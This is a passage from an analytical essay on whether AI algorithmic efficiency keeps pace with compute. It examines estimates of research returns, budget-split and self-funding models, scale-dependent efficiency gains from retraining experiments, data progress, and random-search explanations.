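Values near 1 may also be more common than the 30% figure implies, because an r obtained by division is a ratio of two growth rates, and growth rates vary within a limited range. In the five software fields, research input grew by between about 7% and 64% a year and efficiency by between about 11% and 92%. Suppose that research had no effect on progress, and that both rates came at random from the same tenfold range, say 7% to 70%, again with equal probability for equal ratios. The two rates would be within a factor of two of each other 51% of the time, giving an r between 0.5 and 2. It would then be unremarkable for three or four values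 out of five to fall in that range, even though none of them would measure returns to research.

This possibility is hard to dismiss because Erdil and colleagues found that the data often fail to show that research matters at all. Stockfish is an exception, so it is stronger evidence than several fields for which we have only average growth rates.

### Shared data and the choice of fields

The calculations above treat every estimate as independent, but many are not. The studies of frontier AI companies reuse the same figures for vision, language models and headcount. Among the software fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning advanced through the same wave of work on neural networks, and their input counts come from the same database. If we count these two fields as one case, three out of four values are in the range, and the probability of at least that many by chance rises from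 3% to 8%.

Shares of progress and values of r can also come from the same measurement. Erdil's 40% share for algorithms in vision and the fitted r of 1.44 both rely on his work with Besiroglu, so an error in the rate of algorithmic progress they estimated would affect both. Chess and SAT solvers appear in both Grace's survey and the work on r. These overlaps make the pattern seem to have been found in more places than it has.

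The choice of fields matters more than the overlaps, because analysts tend to study software that is known to have improved. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, says that mixed integer programming, one of Grace's six fields, attracted attention because its performance had already improved. Gains on other optimisation problems have been less consistent and harder to measure. OpenAI similarly limits its own findings about efficiency. It expects comparable rates of progress on tasks where the field agrees there has been substantial progress and where investment has been comparable.

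The best check on this is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022), a survey that did not start from famous successes. It used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, grouped by the problem they solve. According to MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, a family had eight algorithms on average, of which only a couple improved its efficiency, and the rate of improvement varied enormously. About half of the families improved little or not at all. The others typically improved as fast as hardware or faster, at least on problems of moderate size.

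So rough parity with hardware is common among algorithms that improved, but not among algorithms in general. Some of the stagnant families may have had few people working on them, in which case their lack of progress is weak evidence about r. Others may already be close to the best possible algorithm. Thompson and Sherry also measured worst-case running time, which can miss gains on the problems people actually need to solve.

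A hypothetical example shows how strong the selection effect could be. Suppose half of all fields have returns close to zero, and in the other half r is spread evenly on a log scale from 0.3 to 3. Then 30% of all fields would have an r within a factor of two of 1. If only the second half improved enough to attract a study, 60% of the studied fields would fall in that range.

Selection matters less if the question is only about AI, which has clearly been improving. Low returns in a neglected branch of computer science need not lower estimates for language models. But selection weakens the argument from other fields to AI, because those fields were included partly for making the kind of progress that gives a moderate or high r. A fairer test would choose fields before looking at how much they had improved. Thompson and Sherry's list of algorithm families would be a good starting point, though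 someone would first have to count the researchers who worked on each family, including those who found nothing.

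## Explanations from how investment is divided and funded

Parity might come from how laboratories divide their spending. A laboratory that wants better AI can buy more compute or pay for research into efficiency, and if it balances the two sensibly, perhaps neither can get far ahead of the other. Erdil built a small model of this idea, which he describes as speculative. A separate argument is that if progress in a field funds the field's research, growth can be steady only for particular values of r.

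### A budget divided between compute and efficiency

Erdil assumes that performance P is a product of factors, such as compute and efficiency, so the growth rate of P is the sum of the factors' growth rates. Each factor follows the Jones law with its own θ, λ and β. A single budget pays for all of them, and whoever controls it divides it so that an extra dollar adds the same amount to the growth of P whichever factor it is spent on. The budget grows exponentially at rate g.

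Under the Jones law, an extra dollar spent on a factor raises its growth rate by λ times that growth rate, divided by current spending on the factor. Equal gains from compute (c) and efficiency (e) therefore mean that

λ_c × g_c / I_c = λ_e × g_e / I_e.

On a steady path the growth rates g_c and g_e are constant, so the ratio of I_c to I_e must be constant too. Both kinds of spending then grow at the rate g, like the budget as a whole. Since each factor grows r times as fast as its own input,

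g_c = r_c × g and g_e = r_e × g.

Each factor contributes to growth in proportion to its returns. The table applies this to a budget that grows at 0.4 a year, and uses an r of 1 for compute because compute accumulates from spending.

| r for efficiency | Growth of compute | Growth of efficiency | Growth of performance | Efficiency's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |
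| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 67% |

The result requires the split of the budget to stay constant, but the split doesn't have to be a good one. A laboratory that always spends 90% of its money on compute gets the same shares of growth as one that always spends 10%. Its methods will be less efficient at any given date, but they will improve at the same rate. Equal gains give a reason to expect a constant split.

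The split the model predicts between research and compute looks wrong. If compute and efficiency contribute equally and λ is 1 for compute, the rule gives research λ_e times as much money as compute, so research should get no more than half the budget unless λ_e is above 1. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, not counting salaries. The comparison is rough because it omits the compute used to serve customers, which better methods also make more productive.

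### What happens when the assumptions change

The rule of equal gains runs into trouble when λ is 1 for both factors. Every dollar spent on a factor then adds the same amount to growth, however many others go to the same place, so the best split at any instant is all or nothing. Say that a million dollars of compute adds 3% to performance and a million dollars of research adds 2%. The laboratory should put everything into compute. But further proportional gains get more expensive as compute grows, and with a β of 1, a million dollars will add only 2% once compute has risen by half. From then on, the laboratory does best by switching to whichever option is slightly ahead, which keeps the two level:

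θ_c × F_c^(−β_c) = θ_e × F_e^(−β_e).

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives β_c × g_c = β_e × g_e. Since r is 1/β when λ is 1, contributions are again proportional to r. In this case the budget doesn't have to grow exponentially.

When λ is above 1, as the median fit was in four fields of software, the split with equal gains is the worst one, because concentrating the money is more productive. The laboratory would do best to move its whole budget back and forth. If the budget grows exponentially, the contributions averaged over many switches are still proportional to r.

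Whether the budget grows exponentially matters more when λ differs between the factors. If the budget is flat, each factor grows as a power of time and contributes in proportion to 1/β instead of λ/β. For example, if λ and β are both 1 for compute and both 0.5 for efficiency, r is 1 for each factor, but efficiency supplies two thirds of the progress with a flat budget.

Erdil's rule also considers only today's growth rate. A laboratory that looks ahead would take into account that an improvement made now leaves the next one harder to find. If it values the logarithm of P at every future date, discounted at a rate ρ, its steady spending on each factor is proportional to

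λ × r / (ρ + λ × g).

A very impatient laboratory spends in proportion to λ × r, as under Erdil's rule, and a perfectly patient one spends in proportion to r. If r is 1 for both factors, and λ is 1 for compute and 0.5 for efficiency, the impatient laboratory spends a third of its budget on efficiency research and the patient one spends half. Both eventually get half their progress from each factor. Looking ahead causes a bigger problem for the model if investors expect conditions to change, because they might spend years moving money from one factor to the other, and the shares of progress during those years would not reflect the returns.

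The assumption that the factors multiply is harder to relax. Raising a factor to a fixed power is harmless, since it only multiplies that factor's r. But suppose the two are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, as in

1/P = 1/F_c + 1/F_e.

If the two factors are complements, the one that lags behind limits performance, and spending shifts towards it. With an r of 1 for compute and 2 for efficiency, Erdil's rule of equal gains would then make efficiency grow only a third faster than compute, not twice as fast. The stronger the complementarity, the closer the two growth rates get, whatever the returns, so equal growth does not imply equal returns. If the factors were close substitutes, spending would instead move to whichever improved more easily, and that factor would supply nearly all the progress. Effective compute is defined as the product of compute and efficiency,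 so these complications affect AI only if efficiency gains depend on scale.

Some progress in hardware comes from outside the field. If spending on compute grows at 0.4 a year and chips improve at 0.3 because of this outside progress, compute grows at 0.7. Efficiency with an r of 1 still grows at 0.4, which is 36% of the combined growth, and an estimate that ignored the improvement in chips would put r at 0.57. Erdil leaves such outside progress out of the comparison and expects the model to work best in machine learning, where compute has grown much faster than hardware has improved. The figures support this. Ho and colleagues report that compute rose a million-fold over nine years, a growth rate of 1.54 a year. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute each year, as Tadepalli estimates, better hardware accounts for only about a sixth of that growth.

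### Explanation or restatement

In Erdil's model, an even split of progress implies an r of 1 for efficiency, but the assumptions require neither. The exponents λ and β describe how hard the research is, and dividing a budget differently can't change them. All three rows of the table above satisfy all of the model's assumptions.

Erdil concedes much of this. He says that an r of order one is another way of phrasing parity, though perhaps a useful one, and that he knows of no other explanation that is completely satisfactory.

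Parity also depends on dividing progress into exactly two factors. Efficiency could be divided further into better network designs, better data and better training methods. If spending on each grows at the same rate, their returns add up, so three parts with an r of 1 each would give efficiency as a whole an r of 3. For the whole to have an r of 1, the parts would need to average a third. So "each factor has returns near one" can't be a general law. It could hold for efficiency as a whole, but that would still leave unexplained why the returns to all the ways of improving efficiency add up to about 1.

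One reader who replied to Erdil's post liked parity as a stylised fact and hoped people would check it in more fields, but noted that the model does not obviously deal with the costs of investments, as opposed to their returns. The model does include costs, because its budget is in money, but it leaves out changes in prices. If the budget grows at 0.4 a year while researchers' pay rises at 0.1, the amount of research grows at 0.3. With an r of 1 for both factors and constant chip prices, efficiency would then supply 43% of progress instead of half.

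The model goes beyond restatement in predicting r from shares of progress alone, without data on research input. Its predictions can be compared with the values that others fitted using counts of papers or authors. For computer vision, a 40% share implies an r of 0.67, but Erdil and colleagues' fitted value is 1.44, with a 90% interval that starts at 0.82. For language models, the shares imply about 0.7, or 0.9 after removing the hardware improvement estimated above, but Ho and Whitfill's fitted value is 1.89, and the interval starts at 1.07.

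Both predictions are therefore too low, though the intervals don't account for errors in the underlying data. The figures would be consistent if investment in compute had grown about twice as fast as research input. That is plausible for years when developers were rapidly building larger models, but it contradicts the model's assumption of a constant split. Erdil found a close match for the American economy, but it doesn't extend to the AI fields he wanted to explain.

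### Research that pays for itself

The model takes the growth of the budget as given. In many fields, though, success brings in the money for more research. Suppose that research input is proportional to F^φ, where φ measures how strongly funding responds to progress (a different use of the letter from those in the notations compared earlier). Substituting this into the Jones law gives

growth rate of F = constant × F^(λφ − β).

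The growth rate stays the same as F rises only if λφ equals β, or in other words if

r × φ = 1.

A field that funds itself in this way and grows steadily must therefore have an r of 1/φ. If funding rises one for one with efficiency, φ and r both equal 1.

Steady growth would be a sensitive test if the funding assumption were true. In the next table, β is 0.5 and efficiency starts out tripling every year, which is a growth rate of 1.10.

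| r × φ | Growth rate after five years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 1.2 | 2.44 |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 3.6 years |

Over five years, a product of 0.5 or 1.5 would be easy to distinguish from 1, but 0.95 or 1.05 would not. The infinite value means only that the equation must stop holding before that point.

This argument for an r near 1 follows from the equation and reverses a familiar criticism of growth theory. *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec, 2010) discusses equations in which absolute growth is proportional to some power of the level already reached. If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is lower, the growth rate gradually falls to zero, and if it is higher, the level reaches infinity in finite time. Critics ask why a real economy should sit at exactly 1, when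 no amount of data could rule out a tiny deviation. In a field that funds itself, the power is 1 + λφ − β, and in the argument for an r near 1, steady growth is evidence that this power is close to 1.

Economists study economies of this type using "lab equipment" models, in which research uses up part of what the economy produces. The lecture notes *The Lab-Equipment Model* (2015) point out that Daron Acemoglu's textbook version relies on two exact conditions of this sort. Growiec proves that any model that must produce a growth pattern chosen in advance, exponential or otherwise, needs at least one such condition.

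But the exact condition doesn't have to involve r. Growiec notes that Jones applied it to population growth, on the grounds that people reproduce in proportion to their number. In Erdil's model it applies to the budget, which grows exponentially by assumption, so r can take any value. We can infer that r is near 1 only if we already know that funding comes from progress and that φ is about 1.

### Whether funding rises one for one with progress

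There is no obvious reason for φ to be 1. Suppose better methods make AI services proportionally cheaper, and demand has a constant elasticity η, so that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity customers buy by about η%. Revenue is then proportional to F^(η − 1). If a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on research, φ is η − 1, so a φ of 1 requires an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 1, better methods would not change the total amount customers spend. Better methods also make new products possible, which could raise φ.

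The same revenue also buys compute, which weakens the case for an r of 1. Let revenue be proportional to effective compute raised to the power ψ, and let companies spend a constant share of it on both compute and research. Compute grows as fast as spending and efficiency r times as fast, so steady growth requires

ψ × (1 + r) = 1.

An r of 1 now goes with a ψ of 0.5. If revenue rose one for one with effective compute, growth would be steady at an r of zero and would accelerate at any positive r. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition for acceleration, in which revenue can also pay for data and AI can do some of the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a network of industries whose discoveries help one another. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops outweigh the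 rising difficulty of research. In models like these, steady growth restricts the combined strength of the loops, so it cannot by itself determine r for AI software.

AI budgets have come largely from outside investors. Investors pay for revenue they expect later, so their money can arrive well before the progress that justifies it. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that growing AI companies already use revenue to buy more chips, but these companies also use outside funding.

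Outside money removes the need for an exact condition. If research input is proportional to F^φ multiplied by an outside contribution that grows at a rate n, then steady growth is possible whenever r × φ is below 1, at the rate

g_F = r × n / (1 − r × φ).

With a φ of 1 and an n of 0.2, efficiency grows steadily at 0.2 a year if r is 0.5 and at 0.8 a year if r is 0.8. Progress in such a field also depends on investment, since halving n would eventually halve the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the size of the economy may limit the growth of compute.

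Growth in the American economy has been fairly steady even though r × φ is well below 1. Higher productivity raises output, which pays for research. TFP growth of 1.5% a year goes with 2.1% growth in output per worker, so φ is about 1.4. With research spending measured in goods, r was about 0.24, so r × φ is roughly 0.34. The rest of the growth in research spending, about 4 percentage points a year, came from a larger workforce and a rising share of output going to research.

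For AI, there is little evidence that growth has been steady. We also cannot check the argument by estimating φ as the growth of research input divided by the growth of efficiency. On a steady path this ratio is the inverse of r, so multiplying it by r would give 1 in any field, even one whose funding was unrelated to its progress. An independent estimate of φ would have to measure how much research budgets rose because of a change in efficiency that investors did not expect, such as a sudden discovery.

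## The explanation that efficiency gains depend on growing compute

Efficiency may keep pace with compute because it depends on compute. If more compute helps researchers find better methods, or makes existing methods more useful, measured efficiency will rise whenever compute does, regardless of how laboratories divide their budgets.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested something like this in 2013 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and algorithms seemed to have improved at a roughly similar rate. He found the coincidence odd because huge, tightly coordinated companies make chips, while algorithms seem to come from many small groups that watch and copy one another. He considered four possible common causes:

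- Digital technologies might improve faster because formal reasoning helps people develop them. But many digital technologies have improved much more slowly.
- Better software tools might speed up work on both chips and algorithms. But people in these fields don't usually give tools that much credit.
- Better algorithms might be what makes each new generation of chips possible. This wasn't the story he had heard.
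- Better hardware might let researchers explore ideas for algorithms that were previously too expensive to try. He thought this roughly fit what he knew of how people design algorithms.

If hardware is the key, Hanson reasoned, governments should subsidise research on hardware before research on algorithms, because better algorithms will follow anyway.

### Two ways for compute to raise efficiency

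Hanson later added that people might already know of better algorithms that don't work on small computers. Suppose an old algorithm takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and a new one takes 1,000 × n. When n is 100, the new algorithm takes ten times as long. The two are equally fast when n is 1,000, and when n is a million the new one is a thousand times faster. This improvement is scale-dependent, so people will record large efficiency gains years after the algorithm's invention, as faster computers let them take on bigger problems.

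An improvement that researchers find by running more experiments can be just as useful on an old computer. This seems to be usual in some of the fields where hardware and software have contributed equally to progress. Newer logic solvers and chess programs, for example, outperform older ones even on old machines. Scale dependence can't explain such gains, though cheaper experiments, such as Stockfish's automated tests, might.

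Cheaper experiments explain why efficiency and compute rise together, but not why r should be near 1. In the Jones law, experiments are part of research input. If experimental compute were the only input and grew as fast as training compute, efficiency would grow r times as fast as compute, and r could still be 0.1 or 10.

### Retraining old and new language models

The best evidence on scale dependence in AI comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They trained old and new designs from scratch to try to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They describe each improvement by a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance the old method reaches with compute C. Standard efficiency figures rest on the assumption that f(C) is the same at every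 scale.

The first experiments changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed prediction error.

| Component | Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network in a stable range | Applied before each layer's main calculation instead of after | 1.87 |
| Optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
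| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a simple operation inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | Three common schedules compared | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying these separate gains overstates the combined gain. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components (all those in the table except the optimizer). Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suspect that an old component works worse in a modern design than it did in its original one.

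Next they trained models of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, to see how each design improved with compute. They compared both Transformers with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of network that Transformers replaced in language modelling. To each design they fitted the formula

prediction error = 1.9 + K × C^(−α),

where K is a constant and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two Transformers therefore improve at almost the same rate as compute grows, while the LSTM falls further and further behind. To reach a fairly high error, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For a lower error it was 29 times as efficient, and the researchers extrapolate a gain of about 77 at the scale of models in 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

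Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide training compute between larger models and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. The "Chinchilla" rule, published in 2022 and named after a language model, was to increase model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues used a published formula for prediction error, rather than training models, to calculate how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan rule. The waste stays below a factor of ten over much of the range that developers use, but it grows at large scales.

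Here is how they account for the gain by 2023, at a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Source | Gain | Share of the gain in doublings | Scale-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% | Yes |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% | No |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% | |

The last factor includes an assumed gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network is used for each piece of text. One of the estimates of r uses a 6,930-fold total from an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which put the scale-dependent part at about 2,700. The revision halves the total but barely changes its growth rate over eleven years, so that estimate of r is still about 0.9.

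### What scale-dependent does and doesn't mean

The Transformer was already useful at small scales, so we can't conclude that 88% of the progress would have disappeared if compute had stopped growing. In the earlier version's results, which Epoch AI reports, the Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. That is less compute than a typical notable model used in 2012, if we extend back from 2023 the growth trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. So once somebody had invented the Transformer, it would have been worthwhile even without bigger computers.

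By the researchers' figures, the efficiency gain was already about 77-fold when it first appeared in 2017, and it grew to about 1,300-fold by 2023, including the contribution of the Chinchilla rule. Measured in doublings, roughly 60% of the 2023 gain was present in 2017, and the rest appeared as compute grew.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using the earlier version's figures. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for models at the growing frontier, but 155-fold for models trained with a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months at the frontier and every 13 months at the fixed scale. Almost all of the fixed-scale gain came from the Transformer, so progress at that scale has been much slower since then.

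Growing compute may also have made the improvements easier to discover, because a method's advantage can increase with scale. A method with a small benefit in small experiments is hard to tell apart from a well-tuned version of the old one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale, so researchers running small experiments would reject them. Forethought considers what would have happened if nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would then be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would be very likely to notice it.

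### The limits of the extrapolation

The largest of these experiments used far less compute than frontier models. According to Epoch AI, those in the earlier version used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The estimates for 2023 therefore extrapolate the fitted curves by four or five orders of magnitude.

Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues narrowed and widened the gap between the Transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25%, keeping each model's error at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain across this range, so their importance is better established than the size of the total.

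The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because developers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap. But treating mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two probably understates scale dependence. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, so the size of the correction is unclear.

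The measured rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but are each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. Relative to ordinary Transformers, efficiency is always twice as high, so its growth rate is zero. An r based on the LSTM comparison would be positive even if researchers had found nothing new over the period.

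### A model with equal shares

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how far this could mislead an analyst. Analysts usually assume that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = A × T.

They observe C and T and calculate A as C/T. But suppose the truth is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms now help only if there is enough compute to use them. When algorithms are ahead of compute, min(A, T) is T, so capability is T². An analyst who divides by T concludes that efficiency equals T.

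The next table holds the true A at 1,000, so nobody discovers anything.

| Compute T | Capability C | Efficiency the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

In the first three rows, inferred efficiency grows at the same rate as compute, and the analyst credits each with half of the progress. In the last row, compute has overtaken the algorithms, and after that efficiency can rise only if research improves A.

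The equal shares follow from the form of the model, whatever the values of λ and β and however the budget is divided. Getting an r of 1 also requires assuming that research input grows as fast as compute. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input then gives 1, even though the calculation doesn't use the exponents that define r. If research input grew half as fast as compute, the same method would give an r of 2. The assumption is reasonable where research consists mainly of experiments and their compute grows in step with training runs. It is less reasonable where researchers' time is the main input, because hiring doesn't have to keep pace with the size of training runs.

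One weakness of the model is that a laboratory whose algorithms are ahead of its compute gains nothing from improving them further, except to prepare for future growth. A laboratory that timed its research perfectly would keep A level with T. True efficiency would then grow as fast as compute, and research input would have to grow at 1/r times that rate. Dividing the growth rates would give the true r. The shares would still be equal, but there would be no reason to expect r to be 1.

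### How strong scale dependence would have to be

More generally, suppose capability grows as T^(1+s), where T is compute and s measures the strength of scale dependence. Inferred efficiency is then T^s, and its share of progress is s/(1 + s). Capability growing as the square of compute is the case s = 1.

| s | Efficiency's share | r if research input grows as fast as compute | r if it grows half as fast |
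|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 67% | 2 | 4 |

The fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers give a value for s. To match a retro Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute C such that C^(−0.067) is proportional to T^(−0.089). So C is proportional to T^(0.089/0.067), or T^1.33, and s is 0.33. With the modern Transformer's exponent, s is 0.39.

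These values are too low to explain parity by themselves. The split that Ho and colleagues found for language models would require an s of about 0.7. Growing compute would account for about half of that, and the rest would have to come from discoveries (including the Transformer's initial advantage) or better data. Even if the gap between the exponents were 25% wider, s would rise to only about 0.5.

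Other references give other values. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the two scaling rules. When a Transformer that follows the Chinchilla rule is compared with one that follows the Kaplan rule, the formula gives an s of about 0.6 at around 10²³ FLOP, rising towards 1 at much larger scales. That is close to the T² of the simple model only because the Kaplan rule happens to divide extra compute so badly. Scale dependence can therefore produce equal shares, but it gives no general reason why s should be 1.

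### Methods that researchers chose because compute was growing

The experiments also leave the direction of causation unclear. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. A company that plans to train a model ten times as large next year has little reason to look for methods that only help small ones. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that incentives influence which technologies people develop.

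If that is right, past gains at small scale are a poor guide to what researchers could achieve if compute stopped growing. Researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Compute would then have influenced the direction of research more than the amount of progress available. The argument is plausible, but the retraining experiments can't test it because they include only methods that people developed.

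### Gains from better data

Better training data doesn't fit neatly into either mechanism. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data accounts for much of what analysts call algorithmic progress. He compares two families of open models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3, whose designs and training setups he describes as nearly identical. Qwen3 performs far better, he writes, mainly because it has more training data and that data is much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. He also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI were each earning roughly $1 billion in annual revenue. His essay relies on experience in the field and offers no measurements, but like Ho and Whitfill, he proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data.

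In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a test much like this. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction errors depend on the text and so could not be compared. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together raised efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two factors would give.

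Gundlach and colleagues could not have found this effect because they trained every model on the same collection of web text. Data may explain some of the remaining factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues also measured prediction error, and better data probably improves benchmark scores more than prediction error, so a factor of 12 on benchmarks can't simply account for the difference.

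The gains from data may also shrink with scale, though they would have to grow for the compute explanation to hold. Patel and Han argue that small models have little capacity and benefit from careful selection, whereas large ones can absorb almost anything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps at small scale but hurts with enough compute. Synthetic data does depend on compute, since developers generate it by running existing models.

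Work on model design may have been important despite the low figure for recipes. Patel and Han think it mainly made large training runs possible, for example by preventing instability. A technique that does this saves no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where training is already stable, but may be indispensable for a run a million times larger. Their experiment therefore probably misses some of the strongest scale dependence.

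### Progress without more compute

In the simple model with algorithms ahead of compute, there would be no progress at fixed compute. Actual progress has been well above zero. Forethought reports a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Patel and Han report a 15-fold gain at a fixed 10¹⁹. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. The comparison suggests that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI also found that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely reason.

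DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is a more ambiguous case. Its final training run took about 2.8 million hours on export-limited chips, while one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models took about 31 million hours on more powerful ones. Efficiency seems to have replaced compute here, but Josephson notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute can still benefit from these methods if that tenth is large enough.

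### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to retrain models with old and new methods at larger scales. If the gains depend on scale as strongly as the extrapolations suggest, the curves for the two sets of methods should keep diverging at 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOP. If the curves run parallel there, the gains came from discoveries that work at any scale. Patel and Han similarly suggest repeating their experiment with more compute to find out whether the gains from data or from model design depend more on scale.

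A sudden fall in the price of compute would be informative too, if research budgets stayed the same. Each explanation predicts a different response:

- If existing methods work better at scale, measured efficiency should jump as soon as developers train larger models, without any new methods.
- If compute helps by paying for more experiments, efficiency should rise gradually as researchers find improvements, and those improvements should also work in small models.
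- If parity comes from the division of budgets, as in Erdil's model, cheaper chips should raise compute but leave efficiency growth unchanged, because spending on research has not changed.

Real price changes are rarely this clean, since laboratories would probably spend some of the savings on more experiments. A laboratory could get closer to the ideal case by fixing the size of its largest training runs for a year while continuing to expand its experimental compute. If improvements continued at the same rate, the size of the training runs would not have been the constraint.

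Hanson's own prediction applies outside AI. Computers had almost stopped getting faster at doing one step after another, but they were still getting better at doing many steps at once. If hardware drives algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed for step-by-step algorithms and continued for parallel ones. But researchers may have moved to parallel algorithms because the hardware favoured them, so a slowdown in step-by-step algorithms might come from a loss of researchers rather than directly from the hardware. Separating these two causes would require a measure of research input for each kind of algorithm.

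## The explanation from random search for better designs

Research itself might have an r of 1 because it works by trial and error, with researchers trying one design after another and keeping the best so far. Under simple assumptions, this kind of search gives an r of exactly 1. Balanced budgets and growing compute might explain why efficiency keeps pace with compute, but they don't explain why research would have this value of r.

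### Keeping the best of many draws

Suppose that every possible design has a cost, such as the compute it needs to reach a fixed performance, and that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Researchers pick designs at random. The probability that one design costs more than x is 1 − x, so the probability that all of N designs do is (1 − x)^N. Adding this up over every x from 0 to 1 gives the expected cost of the cheapest design:

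expected lowest cost = 1/(N + 1).

The expected lowest cost is 0.1 after 9 draws and 0.01 after 99. When the number of draws is large, doubling it halves the expected lowest cost and so doubles efficiency, which makes r equal to 1.

When the best cost so far is c, the next draw has a probability c of beating it, and a design that beats it costs c/2 on average. So on average, each success halves both the cost and the chance that the next draw succeeds. In the Jones law, λ and β are therefore both 1, as they are for a stock that grows with spending.

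In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) used random search among a fixed set of possibilities to explain why manufacturing costs fall as output accumulates. His theory also allows for a slow start, irregular improvements and an eventual end to progress. For example, if no design can cost less than 0.01, the expected lowest cost is about 0.020 after 99 draws and 0.011 after 999, so ten times as much search reduces the cost by only 45%.

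r can be 1 even if costs aren't spread evenly over the whole range. After many draws, only designs with costs near zero matter, and r is 1 if the density of costs near zero is neither zero nor infinite. A wide range of distributions meets this condition, which is the best argument for treating 1 as a default.

But the argument depends on the scale on which costs are evenly spread. If they were instead spread evenly across orders of magnitude, from a millionth to 1, the best of nine draws would typically cost about 1/250,000, and further search would hardly help.

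### How the tail determines returns

More generally, let the share of designs that cost less than c be c^k. Since efficiency is 1/c, the share of designs with an efficiency above x is x^(−k). This is a Pareto distribution with tail index k, and a higher k means that outstanding designs are rarer. The best of N designs is roughly a one-in-N design, so

x^(−k) ≈ 1/N, and therefore x ≈ N^(1/k).

The returns parameter r is 1/k, so r is 1 when costs are evenly spread, which is the case where k is 1. Matching this result to the integrated Jones equation gives λ = 1 and β = k, so the difficulty exponent β measures how quickly good designs become rare.

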